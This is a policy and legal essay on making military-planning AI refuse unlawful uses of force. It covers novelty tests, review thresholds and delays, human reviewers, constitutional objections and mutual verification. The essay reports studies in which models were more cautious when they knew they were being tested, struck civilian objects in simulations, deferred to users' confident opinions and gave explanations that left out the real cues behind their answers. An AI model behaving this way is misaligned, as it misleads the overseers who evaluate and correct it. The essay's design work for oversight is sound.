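Governments will offer justifications for force that an AI system's rules do not cover, however often designers update those rules. A theory of self-defence is new if the chosen outside authority has neither accepted nor rejected it. The authority's silence is weak evidence of whether force is lawful, so the system could send new theories to human reviewers, but it first has to recognize them.

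### Five questions about a claim of self-defence

Almost every military operation is new in some way, so asking a system whether a claim is "new" would achieve little. It is easier to test the parts of the claim separately:

1. What was the attack?
2. Who carried it out?
3. How near is it, if it has not already begun?
4. Why is force necessary?
5. How much force does the government want to use?

For each answer, the system checks whether the authority has accepted it, rejected it or not addressed it. Self-defence has to satisfy all five conditions, so a single rejection defeats the claim. If the authority has rejected none of the answers but has left at least one unaddressed, the theory is new.

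Suppose a government wants to sink a gang's boats and says the gang's drug shipments are an armed attack because the drugs kill thousands of people a year.

| Question | Government's answer | International Court of Justice | Graham's manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attack? | Shipping deadly drugs | Rejected by its definition | Rejected by its definition |
| By whom? | A gang acting alone | Not addressed | Accepted |
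| How near? | The shipments are continuing | A series of attacks may count | A series of attacks may count |
| Why force? | Arrests have not ended the trade | Rejected if the navy can board the boats | Rejected if the navy can board the boats |
| How much? | Sink the boats and kill the crews | Rejected if less force would do | Rejected if less force would do |

The system should treat a theory of self-defence as already rejected when an authority's definition clearly excludes it. Neither authority mentions drugs, but both define an armed attack as a kind of force, which selling drugs is not. The theory behind the American boat strikes was therefore not novel, and the system could have refused without consulting anyone. If the system only searched the authorities for a theory's details, it would classify this one as novel, and a government could make any rejected claim novel by adding a detail.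 In December 2025, for example, President Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. The label does not change the answer, because the smugglers are still selling the drug.

If the gang instead released fentanyl into a crowded station, that would count as an armed attack under the manual. The self-defence claim would still be new for a system tied to the Court, because the gang acted alone.

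A theory of self-defence can also be new because it combines familiar answers. An authority may accept self-defence against armed groups, against imminent attacks and against a series of small attacks, but never have considered an armed group that is about to begin a series of small attacks. The system should therefore also check whether the authority has accepted the combination.

These checks depend on finding the right passages. *ICJ-Graph* (2026), a collection of the Court's documents with a map of how its decisions cite one another, could help find them. But models have made serious mistakes on such questions. In the experiments in *Large Language Models and International Law*, Meta AI described the Nicaragua judgment as a US Supreme Court case from 2001. Newer models are probably better, but an invented ruling could make a novel theory look settled, in which case the theory would never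 reach reviewers. The system should have to quote the passage it relies on, so that ordinary software can check that the words appear in the judgment.

### New law or doubtful facts

A claim of self-defence can be doubtful because the facts are uncertain or because it relies on a new legal theory. To tell which, the system can assume that everything the government has alleged is true. If the authority's rules then give a clear answer, the doubt is about the facts. For example, a government that can't prove who mined its frigate needs help from divers and intelligence analysts more than from lawyers. But if malware wipes a country's bank records, even perfect evidence leaves open the legal question of whether destroying data is an armed attack.

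The same test helps with theories that AI itself may encourage. Roscini describes other scholars' suggestion that the idea of an imminent attack should expand if AI becomes better than people at predicting attacks. A system might forecast from a president's past behaviour and military strength that the president will sooner or later invade a neighbour, and the neighbour might then claim a right to strike first. Even if the forecast is correct, the invasion could be years away, and Graham's manual rejects force against a threat that is not yet imminent. The theory uses AI forecasts to support an old argument for preventive war. Roscini adds that a forecast is not a certainty, and that a state with more warning has more opportunity to prevent an attack peacefully.

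### When a review is worth the delay

The review rule uses p, L (the cost of false compliance) and D (the cost of false refusal) from the refusal threshold, and adds C, the cost of a review, including the harm from delay. Without a review, the system expects to lose the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × D. If the reviewers are always right, a review costs only C. The system should therefore ask them when

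min(p × L, (1 − p) × D) > C.

If L and D are both 100 and C is 10, the system should ask for a review whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. A review is most valuable at the refusal threshold, where p is 0.5 and the expected loss from deciding alone is 50. If an attack is so close that waiting for a review would cause a loss of more than 50, the system should decide alone whatever the value of p.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong 20% of the time, their errors add an expected loss of 20 to each review, bringing the total to 30. The system should then request review only when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

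A novel theory also makes p unreliable, because the system is guessing what the authority would decide. The system could estimate a range and apply the rule to the value closest to the refusal threshold. Suppose its best estimate is 0.05, but 0.4 is also plausible. The expected loss at 0.05 is only 5, so the system would not ask for a review, but at 0.4 it is 40, which justifies a review even by fallible reviewers.

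### How many cases would reach the reviewers?

Suppose officers give the system 1,000 planning requests a month and 2% of them, or 20, rely on a new theory of self-defence. If the system catches 90% of these, it sends 18 to the reviewers and misses two. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 requests, it sends another 49. The reviewers see 67 cases, of which only 18 contain a new theory.

This problem gets worse when new theories are rarer. If only two requests in 1,000 were novel, the reviewers would still see about 52 cases, and about 50 of them would be false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps more than adding reviewers. With 20 novel requests in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would see 28 cases, and nearly two-thirds would be novel.

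Reviewers can also judge a theory once for a whole campaign. The United States carried out dozens of boat strikes on essentially one set of legal arguments, so those arguments did not need a new review for each boat. Grouping requests also gives the system several chances to notice a theory it missed the first time, although it will often miss the same argument again.

### Lord Goldsmith's advice on Iraq

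O'Keefe's early work on law-following AI included a "Counselor" that an agent would consult when it was unsure of the law. The Counselor would estimate how a fair legal dispute would turn out if everyone knew the relevant facts. It could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expected at least partial automation to work better in the long run. If the Counselor for decisions about war were the deploying government's own lawyer, the system would follow that government's interpretation whenever the law was unclear.

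Britain's decision to invade Iraq shows how such a review can go wrong. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had to decide whether Britain could rely on a revival of the Security Council's 1990 authorization of force or needed another resolution. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the report Sir John Chilcot's committee published in 2016, records how Goldsmith's advice changed.

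In November 2002 Goldsmith told Downing Street that he was "not optimistic" about the legal position and offered to advise immediately. Officials put him off, and when they formally requested his advice in December, they told him not to respond yet. In mid-January, when Britain was already beginning to commit forces to the region, he gave Prime Minister Tony Blair a draft concluding that Britain needed another resolution.

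Over the next few weeks Goldsmith discussed the negotiations over resolution 1441 with British diplomats and American government lawyers, who argued that it did not require another resolution. On 7 March he advised that a further resolution was the safest course, but that "a reasonable case" could be made that war would be lawful without one. He was not confident that a court would agree. Admiral Boyce, who headed the armed forces, and the government's chief civil service lawyer then wanted a yes or no, because their people might be personally liable for taking part in an unlawful war. On 13 March Goldsmith told his officials that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful.

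Goldsmith told the Inquiry that in those six days he had answered a different question, not found more legal arguments. He denied that the political consequences for the government had influenced him. Soldiers and civil servants deserved a clear answer, but that does not explain why the answer was yes. If his estimate of p had moved only from 0.55 to 0.45, the "better view" would have reversed while the law remained almost as doubtful as before.

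The argument also depended on strong evidence that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity to comply. Goldsmith had advised that the views of the UN's weapons inspectors would be highly significant. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and a letter the next day gave Blair's "unequivocal view" that it had. Blair, who wanted to go to war, had in effect certified the fact on which the legal argument depended. Neither letter mentioned the inspectors' views, and the Iraq Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on.

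On 17 March the Cabinet received a short statement of the government's legal position, but not the advice of 7 March, which set out the arguments on both sides. None of the ministers who had read that advice asked why Goldsmith's view had changed. Chilcot's committee did not decide whether the war was legal, but it called the circumstances in which the government settled the question "far from satisfactory".

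An AI system that demanded a yes or no from its reviewers would put the same pressure on them that Boyce's request put on Goldsmith. It should instead ask for a probability and apply a threshold its designers fixed in advance. Reviewers who change their estimate should record which argument or piece of evidence changed it. Someone other than the leader proposing the operation should assess the facts. The system should also send reviewers the question when planning begins, because by March a refusal from Goldsmith would have meant holding back troops who were ready to invade.

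Dissenting opinions should reach everyone who has to decide. The full text of Elizabeth Wilmshurst's resignation letter became public only in 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq. Bindman wrote in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that the letter increased the pressure on the government to publish Goldsmith's advice.

### Choosing the reviewers

| Reviewers | Independence | Likely speed | Main weakness |
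|---|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers | Low | Minutes or hours | They restore the national interpretation |
| Independent national panel | Fairly high, with secure terms | Hours | The government may choose its members |
| Legislative committee | Depends on who controls it | Hours or days | Members may vote with their party |
| Allied lawyers | High, unless the ally wants the operation | Hours or days | Governments must share secrets |
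| International panel | High | Days or longer | Governments will share even less |

An ally should not supply reviewers for an operation that it would take part in or that would defend it. Allied lawyers don't work for the deploying government and may have access to much of its intelligence, but their own government may want the operation to go ahead. The American lawyers who spoke to Goldsmith, for example, worked for a government that wanted Britain to join its war.

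A legislative committee has more democratic authority than a panel of lawyers, but it would add little independence in a parliamentary system where the governing party controls the committee. Party loyalty can be just as strong in Congress. A committee would be more useful for checking completed reviews than for answering a difficult legal question overnight.

A standing national panel looks like the best choice for urgent cases. Its members would need security clearances, long terms that the government could not cut short, and the right to publish at least their legal reasoning afterwards. The United States already has a secret court whose judges serve fixed terms of up to seven years and review applications for intelligence surveillance, so outsiders can handle classified cases. However, that court has approved nearly all the applications it has received, which may mean that the applications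 were careful or that the judges were lenient. An international panel could help by answering hypothetical questions in advance, which would not require secret intelligence.

### What the system does while it waits

Designers also need a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. If the system then helps automatically, officials can get its help by keeping the reviewers from meeting, and if it refuses automatically, an enemy can weaken the country's defences by jamming its communications. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes checking agents' actions against machine-readable legal instruments as they happen, lists failure of the channel to human reviewers as a separate problem. The safest default is probably to return to the ordinary refusal threshold, using the system's latest estimate of p.

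The time limit for review should depend on the danger. A system should not wait for lawyers before helping to intercept a missile in flight, because that case involves no novel theory. If a neighbour is fuelling its missiles, reviewers may have half an hour. Before the raid on Caracas, they could have had much longer, since the American government's legal opinion was dated eleven days before the attack.

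While the system waits for the reviewers, it can help with anything that would be lawful whatever they decide, such as tracking the neighbour's missiles, preparing air defences, moving civilians to shelter and drafting a warning. Roscini notes that a victim is generally expected to demand an end to the attack before using force, unless this would be futile, and that an autonomous system would have to make the demand itself or leave a person time to do so. The wait is a good time to make that demand, and the reply may reduce the need for force.

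Preparing the strike itself before the reviewers approve is harder to justify, because officers may use a finished plan without approval. But if the system starts planning only after approval, the missiles may be gone before the plan is ready. The system could prepare a plan early only when waiting would prevent a lawful defence, and keep it locked until the reviewers approve.

Officials might also delay a request until there is no time for review. The system can record when they first received the intelligence, and reviewers can afterwards examine every case in which time ran out. A later review cannot undo a missile strike, but it can stop the system from helping with another. American surveillance law similarly lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance in an emergency before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves it, but requires an application to the court within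 seven days.

### How well do models judge the use of force?

Testing of language models has not kept up with their military use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the American military used language models to identify and prioritize targets in Iran, while developers still set most of their own safety standards. Most published tests of models' legal judgment cover how armies fight, not whether a state may go to war.

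Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for breaches of 161 customary rules on the conduct of war. Most models refused most of the prompts. A short safety instruction improved most models' explanations, but technical language and requests for computer code still exposed weaknesses. This matters for planning systems because military staff routinely use technical language.

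Models did worse when they had to choose actions themselves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. All three are now old, but *ARMOR 2025* (2026) still found large differences among the 21 models it tested with 519 prompts based on American military doctrine.

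A newer experiment does concern the decision to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The 32 scenarios varied in the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. Each model judged each scenario ten times under each of two conditions, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

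The mean willingness was 20.7 out of 100. It fell to 7.3 in the second condition, which added one sentence to inform the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on willingness in 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models when it was added.

None of the 32 scenarios mentioned an attack, an invitation or a Security Council authorization, so international law would forbid the war in every one. A law-following system should have answered zero each time, whatever the chance of success. Chupilkin did not ask the models about the law, so the results do not show whether they would have called the war legal. They do show that a model's ordinary answers about whether to fight are a poor substitute for a legal judgment, and that a model may look safer in an obvious test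 than it is in use.

Other experiments have the same limitation. In *The Prompt War* (2025), a model's decision to intervene depended more on domestic support and the probability of victory than on international condemnation. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes a war game that tested three models' strategy rather than their knowledge of the Charter. *Poli-Bias* (2026) comes closer to a legal test. It asks models to classify an aggressor's conduct under international law and, in a separate task, to write the strongest legal defence of that conduct, including arguments from self-defence.

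Designers could adapt Chupilkin's method to the law on the resort to force. The scenarios would vary the five parts of a self-defence claim, which should change the model's estimate of p, and two facts that should not change it, such as the chance of victory and the war's popularity. Two versions of each of these seven would give 128 scenarios. Testers should run every scenario with and without an obvious sign that it is a test.

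### Flattery, false reasons and approval by habit

Chupilkin cites earlier research showing that models adjust their answers to a user's beliefs. An officer who attaches a confident legal opinion to a request may therefore lower the system's estimate of p even if the opinion contains no good argument. To detect this, designers could give one copy of the system only the facts and another both the facts and the opinion. If the second estimate is much lower and the opinion contains no new fact or relevant authority, the case should go to reviewers.

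The system's explanation may also be misleading. Roscini argues that a system reporting a 90% chance of attack should also give its grounds. This is a sensible minimum, but Chupilkin cites evidence that models' explanations can omit the cues that affected their answers. Reviewers can test an explanation by changing the facts. If the system names the fuelling of the missiles as decisive, its estimate should change when reviewers remove the fuelling from the request.

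Roscini warns that large amounts of data, short deadlines and deference to machines can turn a human reviewer into a "rubber stamp". A reviewer who sees 49 false alarms among 67 cases may also stop reading carefully. Reviewers should record their own estimates before they see the system's. Auditors could also add a few invented requests with clear legal answers and count how many unlawful ones the reviewers approve. No invented request should reach a weapon or an operational unit.

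### When is a mistake excusable?

Even a careful system will sometimes help a state to use force by mistake. Deeks considers a state whose armed autonomous submarines mistake the peaceful passage of two foreign warships for an imminent attack and sink the ships. Under strict liability, the state would have broken the law however careful it had been, but it might not have under the standard Deeks tentatively prefers, good faith and objective reasonableness. Governments' reactions after the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 lend this standard some support, since several seemed to accept that a mistake of fact might excuse a state.

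The state would have to prove it had acted reasonably. For an AI system, Deeks would expect good training data, realistic testing and legal reviews of the weapon. Deeks also proposes requiring very high confidence in the system's performance, having friendly hackers attack it, and testing it against a rival AI. If governments think reasonableness does not require all this, Deeks suggests they adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution".

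This standard covers mistakes about facts, such as whether a warship was about to fire, but gives much less protection to a government that is wrong about the law. Records of careful testing and human review may help to excuse a state whose system mistakes a fishing boat for an attacking warship. But if a government correctly identifies a boat full of drugs and sinks it on the theory that smuggling is an armed attack, those records will not make the theory correct.

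## Constitutional and sovereignty objections

A government that wants its defence AI to follow an outside authority must first find out whether its constitution allows this. In the United States, the president can probably accept such a restraint, but the restraint is mainly aimed at the president. Congress's power to impose one is less certain. Germany's constitution already commits the country to much of what the restraint would require.

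### The commander in chief

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. Hayward, Kelly and Williams argue that this clause also makes the president answerable for military operations, and so limits arrangements that give command to an international or foreign body. Presidents have still handed over substantial control. In 1918 Woodrow Wilson agreed to put American troops in France under the French general Ferdinand Foch.

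Some members of Congress have long disliked such arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping* describes two attempts in the mid-1990s to keep American troops from serving under UN command. One passed only the House, and President Clinton vetoed a defence bill that contained the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996) that a third bill was unconstitutional, reasoning that the president alone chooses who directs troops in the field.

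A president who may put soldiers under a foreign general can presumably tell a planning system to follow a foreign court's view of the law. The system would command nobody, and the president could still give the task to human staff. But a president who adopts the restraint by order can revoke it the same way, perhaps just before an attack.

Congress could make the restraint last longer by passing a statute, but the 1996 opinion supports a constitutional objection to doing so. The bill let the president waive the ban by certifying to Congress, normally fifteen days ahead, that UN control served national security. OLC thought that even this condition intruded on a power that belongs only to the president. A president's lawyers could raise the same objection to a statute that made planning software refuse certain operations.

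They would have a weaker case, though. The opinion accepts that Congress may set general rules for the military establishment, and a rule about which software the Pentagon may buy looks more like a rule about equipment than a choice of commander. In another opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice accepts that Congress can end hostilities that a president has started, as long as it does so by legislation. If Congress can stop a war, it can presumably also refuse to pay for software that would help plan an unlawful one. The president's argument gets stronger as software replaces human planners, because a limit on the software eventually becomes a limit on command.

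### Foreign judgments, treaty meetings and private experts

In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts must review their cases. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas, which executed Medellín that August. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions in any case to which it is a party, but the majority read this as a promise of future political action, not an order to American judges. The judgment bound the United States internationally but was not American law, and the president could not turn it into law alone.

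The ruling does not stop the Pentagon from building the Court's rules into its software. The majority said that Congress could implement the Court's judgments by statute, and that a president may comply with them by any other constitutional means. Opponents of the restraint can still point out that the majority wanted to leave the "option of noncompliance" with the political branches. A system that automatically followed every new judgment would in practice remove that option, at least until someone switched it off.

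Later decisions under a treaty raise a similar problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but allows its parties to agree on exemptions at their meetings. In 2004 they let American farmers keep using a pesticide, methyl bromide, on conditions such as taking account of existing stocks. An environmental group sued because it thought the US government had ignored the conditions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the conditions were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international meeting, or allowed it to amend a treaty without the Senate. The court read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether the Constitution forbids either.

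Congress had already used a safer method for the same pesticide, tying the American phase-out to the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Congress could similarly tie planning software to the Court's judgments, or to an expert restatement, as they stood on a set date. The software would miss later changes in the law, but nobody abroad could change American rules without American consent.

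Any four of five governments could approve the dated editions proposed earlier, so the United States might be outvoted. A new edition should therefore apply to the US system only after Congress or an agency has adopted it. This gives the deploying government a veto over updates, but the risk is limited because the government could keep an old rule in place but could not loosen it by itself in the week before an attack.

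Relying on private experts also raises the question of whether a government may let people outside it govern at all. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates figures that determine how much telephone companies pay into a public fund. The company only makes recommendations, and a federal agency can change them. The majority contrasted this with a 1930s law the Court had struck down, which let some coal producers write rules for the rest of their industry.

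For expert restatements, this suggests that a panel may advise but a public body must decide. The scheme survived because the government could overrule the private company. If the Pentagon could likewise overrule the panel, the system would return to the national interpretation, which would undermine the purpose of using an outside authority. Congress can avoid this by adopting a finished text itself that neither the Pentagon nor the panel can edit. It is also unclear whether the rule against private lawmaking would apply here, since a rule for the government's own software places no duty on private citizens.

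### An old precedent for consent in advance

Congress has agreed in advance to an international body's decisions on force at least once. Section 6 of the UN Participation Act of 1945, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the president negotiate an agreement to make American forces available to the Security Council. Congress must approve the agreement, which must specify the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and their general location. The president then needs no further authorization to provide those forces when the Council calls for them, but needs a new agreement to provide anything more.

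A statute on planning software could copy this structure. Congress would approve the text and its limits once, and the system would then apply them without congressional approval of each operation. But no president has ever concluded such an agreement, so the precedent is untested. It is also an imperfect match, because the United States could have vetoed any call from the Council, whereas a restraint on planning software is only useful if the president cannot veto it.

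Congress would need to decide what happens if it later votes for a war that the text forbids. American courts let a newer statute override an older treaty. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit used this rule to dismiss a lawsuit by Americans in Nicaragua, who argued that Congress could not keep funding the contras after the International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States. A vote for war could therefore lift the restraint, but it should do so only if the measure expressly mentions the restraint. Many members who voted in October 2002 to let President Bush use force against Iraq said they hoped to strengthen diplomacy, and a system should not treat such a vote as a decision to drop its legal limits.

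### Germany's Basic Law

Germany's Basic Law, its constitution of 1949, was meant to prevent another war of aggression. Article 24 allows the country to join a system of mutual collective security and accept the limits on its sovereignty that this involves. Article 25 makes the general rules of international law part of German law and ranks them above ordinary statutes. Article 26 declares acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations unconstitutional. It specifically mentions preparing a war of aggression, and preparing a war is a task that a planning system helps with.

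If a German court is unsure whether a rule of international law is part of German law under Article 25 of the Basic Law, it must ask the Federal Constitutional Court. The government's own lawyers therefore do not always decide such questions, even when no foreign authority is involved.

In July 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled on German participation in operations in Somalia, in the Adriatic and over Bosnia. It held that Article 24 allows Germany to take part in armed missions within systems such as the UN and NATO, but that the Bundestag, the elected parliament, must approve each armed deployment, normally in advance. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must seek the Bundestag's approval at once and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag demands it.

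Germany could probably pass a law that made its planning system reject uses of force that the Court's rules forbid. But an outside authority's permission could not replace the Bundestag's, because the Constitutional Court held in 2009 that even European integration may not remove parliament's role in deployments. German governments have also been more cautious than the constitution requires. When Germany accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 2008, it excluded disputes about the deployment of its armed forces abroad.

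### Soldiers who refused

The two countries treat the same objection very differently when a human raises it. In April 2003 a German major, Florian Pfaff, stopped working on a military software project because he feared it might support the invasion of Iraq. His superior could not rule this out and would not discuss whether the war was legal. Baudisch (2017), in *Germany v. N*, traces the refusal to Pfaff's belief that the war was illegal. A military court demoted Pfaff to captain.

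The Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff on 21 June 2005. DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005) quotes the court's statement that the right to freedom of conscience "cannot be superseded by an order". JURIST's *German court accepts soldier's anti-Iraq war defense to not following orders* (2005) adds that he had this right without having applied for conscientious objector status. The judges also had grave concerns about the legality of the war and of Germany's contribution to it. Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal*, believes theirs was the first court to give an opinion on that question.

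The defence ministry did not accept the point. In internal guidance for military lawyers, it replied that no competent international body had made a binding finding about the war, according to *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, an article by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union. By that standard a soldier could hardly ever object, because such bodies rarely make binding findings. An AI system that waited for one could hardly ever object either.

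American courts have refused to hear soldiers argue that a war or deployment was illegal. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada would not deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he considered the war illegal. The judge at his court-martial ruled that this was a political question and disallowed the defence. The trial collapsed for other reasons, and the army discharged Watada in 2009. Michael New, an army medic, had the opposite complaint in 1995. He refused to wear UN insignia on a mission to Macedonia and argued that the deployment was unlawful. The military courts treated that as a political question too, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

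The court in Pfaff's case protected a person's conscience and required evidence that his decision was sincere, so the case is not a precedent for giving software a right to refuse. The court also did not let Pfaff stop the project, which could continue with somebody else. But if a planning system refuses, every copy of it refuses, and the army cannot quickly replace it with one that will comply. The case does show that an army can keep working while its members have some freedom to object to a war's legality.

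Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, thinks refusal by a machine could weaken human respect for the law. If a weapon prevents an officer from breaking the law, the officer has not chosen to follow it. This is a serious objection to a weapon that will not fire, but it applies less to a planning system that declines to help, because the officer can still ask human staff to plan the attack and must then decide whether to break the law.

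### The sovereignty argument

Even if a constitution allows the restraint, a government may think it unwise. The argument goes like this:

1. Every state has an inherent right to defend itself.
2. Only a government that answers to its own people may decide how to use that right.
3. An outside authority can be mistaken, slow or hostile.
4. An enemy that knows what the AI will refuse can plan around it.
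5. A state that restrains its AI while its rivals do not makes itself weaker.
6. So no state should let an outside authority restrain its defence AI.

The first premise is true, but a state that has a right can still promise to use it in a certain way. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although it had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open. It relied partly on its rights as a neutral state. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, ruled against Germany in 1923 and called the power to make such commitments "an attribute of State sovereignty". On that view, a government that binds its AI to outside authorities is exercising its sovereignty, at least if nobody forced the government to do so.

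Some states have accepted far stricter limits. Japan's constitution renounces war, and for decades the government's legal bureau held that Japan could not fight in defence of an ally. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe appointed a new head of the bureau, a diplomat who favoured a broader reading, and the following year the cabinet adopted that reading without amending the constitution. Japan's voters could judge the change at the next election. But the episode also shows that a self-imposed limit may achieve little when the government controls its interpretation.

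Accountability is the best reason for caution about outside authorities. If the AI system wrongly refuses to use force and leaves a city undefended, voters can remove their president but not the fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice. The elected government would remain responsible in several ways. The legislature would choose the authority and could repeal the restraint, and the president could still order human staff to act. A president who had to bypass the system would also find it harder to avoid responsibility by citing a classified legal opinion.

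Repeal must not be too easy, or the government will withdraw when the system refuses, and a notice period helps prevent this. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States announced that it no longer accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over Central American disputes, with immediate effect. Its 1946 declaration had promised six months' notice, and the Court held it to that promise. A legislature could also require six months' notice before anyone removed a restraint from a planning system.

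Six months would be far too long for a country under attack to wait, so designers should exempt self-defence against an attack in progress. The system would help to shoot down missiles and stop tanks that had crossed the border, even if the outside authority had objected or had not yet ruled. This answers most of the third premise, because a mistaken or hostile authority could then delay a doubtful first strike but not the defence of a city already under fire.

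Governments would try to stretch the exemption. On 4 August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours. A planning system would have helped with those strikes if the exemption required only a report of an attack, but not if it covered only the force needed to stop an attack still under way, because even the reported attack was over. The American claim in 2026 to be in an "ongoing" conflict with Iran should fail for a similar reason. The exemption has to depend on current sensor data and should end when the attack ends.

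The fourth premise describes a real disadvantage. An enemy that knows the system will not help to strike first can fuel its missiles in the open. But any state that announces a narrow view of self-defence, as Germany has, already gives its enemies this information. The AI only makes the state's behaviour more predictable. Predictability can also prevent wars, because a neighbour that does not expect a surprise attack has less reason to launch one itself. The legislature could publish the legal rules but keep secret how much weight the system gives to false refusals, so that an enemy could not calculate exactly when the system would help. A small legislative committee would then have to check that weight, because a government could otherwise use the secrecy to make the restraint meaningless.

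The remaining part of the argument concerns the last chance to strike before an attack begins. The exemption does not cover this case, human staff may be too slow, and a mistaken refusal could lead to thousands of deaths. A government with a hostile nuclear power as a neighbour has good reason to want a looser rule for this case than one whose neighbours are its allies.

### How the objection changes with the authority

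| Authority | Whom the government fears | When the objection is strongest | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | A rival with a veto | The system needs the Council's permission | Accept self-defence and consent as alternatives |
| International Court of Justice | Judges whose jurisdiction it never accepted | The system must follow future judgments | Adopt existing judgments as of a fixed date |
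| General Assembly | A majority that votes by alliance | A condemnation interrupts a lawful defence | Exempt attacks in progress |
| Regional organization | A dominant neighbour | A small member needs approval to act | Use decisions only as evidence of consent or a request for help |
| Expert panel | People whom no voter chose | The panel can revise its own text | Have the legislature adopt each edition |

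A rival's veto on the UN Security Council matters only if the system needs the Council's permission. If the system instead treats the Council's condemnations as prohibitions, a state with an ally among the permanent members risks little, because the ally can veto a condemnation.

The Assembly's majorities are harder to guard against. Over several months in 1971, Pakistan's army killed huge numbers of people in what is now Bangladesh. Indian troops crossed into the territory in November, and Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December. On 7 December the Assembly called for a cease-fire and withdrawal by 104 votes to 11. India kept fighting, and Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered nine days later. An Indian system tied to the Assembly would probably have refused to help with the final advance, although it could have kept defending the airfields under the exemption. It is still hard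 to say whether the advance was lawful, but many Indians would regard that refusal as proof that no foreign majority should have such a power.

For a small state, a regional organization may be the most worrying choice. Ghana, for example, has more reason to fear Nigeria's influence in ECOWAS than the opinions of a court in The Hague. The worry about experts is their legitimacy rather than their power, and it is greater because they come from a narrow range of countries. That problem largely disappears once an elected legislature has read and adopted their text.

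The sovereignty argument is strong against a system that needs a political body's permission for each operation, but much weaker against a published text that the state's own legislature has adopted and can repeal with notice.

### Binding two rivals at once

The fifth premise is much weaker if rivals accept the restraint together. Suppose two governments each have a planning system and rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows the ranking for either government.

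| | Rival's system restrained | Rival's system unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Own system restrained | 3 | 1 |
| Own system unrestrained | 4 | 2 |

Each government does better without a restraint, whatever its rival does, so both go unrestrained and end up with 2. Both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were restrained, and they could get it by agreeing that each restraint stays in force only while the other does. Neither government could then keep the outcome worth 4, in which it is unrestrained and its rival is restrained, because dropping its own restraint would end the rival's too. The realistic choice is therefore between 3 and 2.

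The table probably exaggerates the problem for a government that has no wish to attack anyone unlawfully. For such a government, the only drawback of the restraint is false refusals, and the benefit of a less frightened rival may outweigh them. It might reasonably adopt the restraint even if its rivals do not, especially with the exemption for attacks in progress. The restraint is meant for governments that want to keep an illegal first strike available, and they lose much more by adopting it.

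Mutual restraint works only if each side can check the other. But monitoring how a state directs its AI agents could expose military secrets, so a more transparent agreement may make its members feel less secure. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss this problem in *Treaty-Following AI* and hope that treaty-following agents would require less intrusive monitoring.

Inspectors could test a system on invented requests and record a digital fingerprint of the approved version. Later they would compare the fingerprint with the version in use, without seeing any real plans. Similarly, under the New START arms control treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads worked.

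But software is easier to hide than a missile. A government could show inspectors the approved system and keep an unrestrained one in another building. If inspectors came once a month and had a 30% chance of finding the second system each time, the chance of it staying hidden for a year would be 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. But a government planning a surprise attack may need the second system for only a week. If the visits fell on random days, about 23% of weeks would contain one, so the chance of discovery in that week would be 0.23 × 0.3, or about 7%.

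This kind of verification would therefore discourage a government from relying on a forbidden system for years, but it could not rule out a surprise attack. Generals planned surprise attacks long before they had computers, so rivals would still need radar, intelligence and air defences. A mutual restraint can slow illegal planning and force the government to involve more people who might object or reveal the plan.

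### Who could impose the restraint

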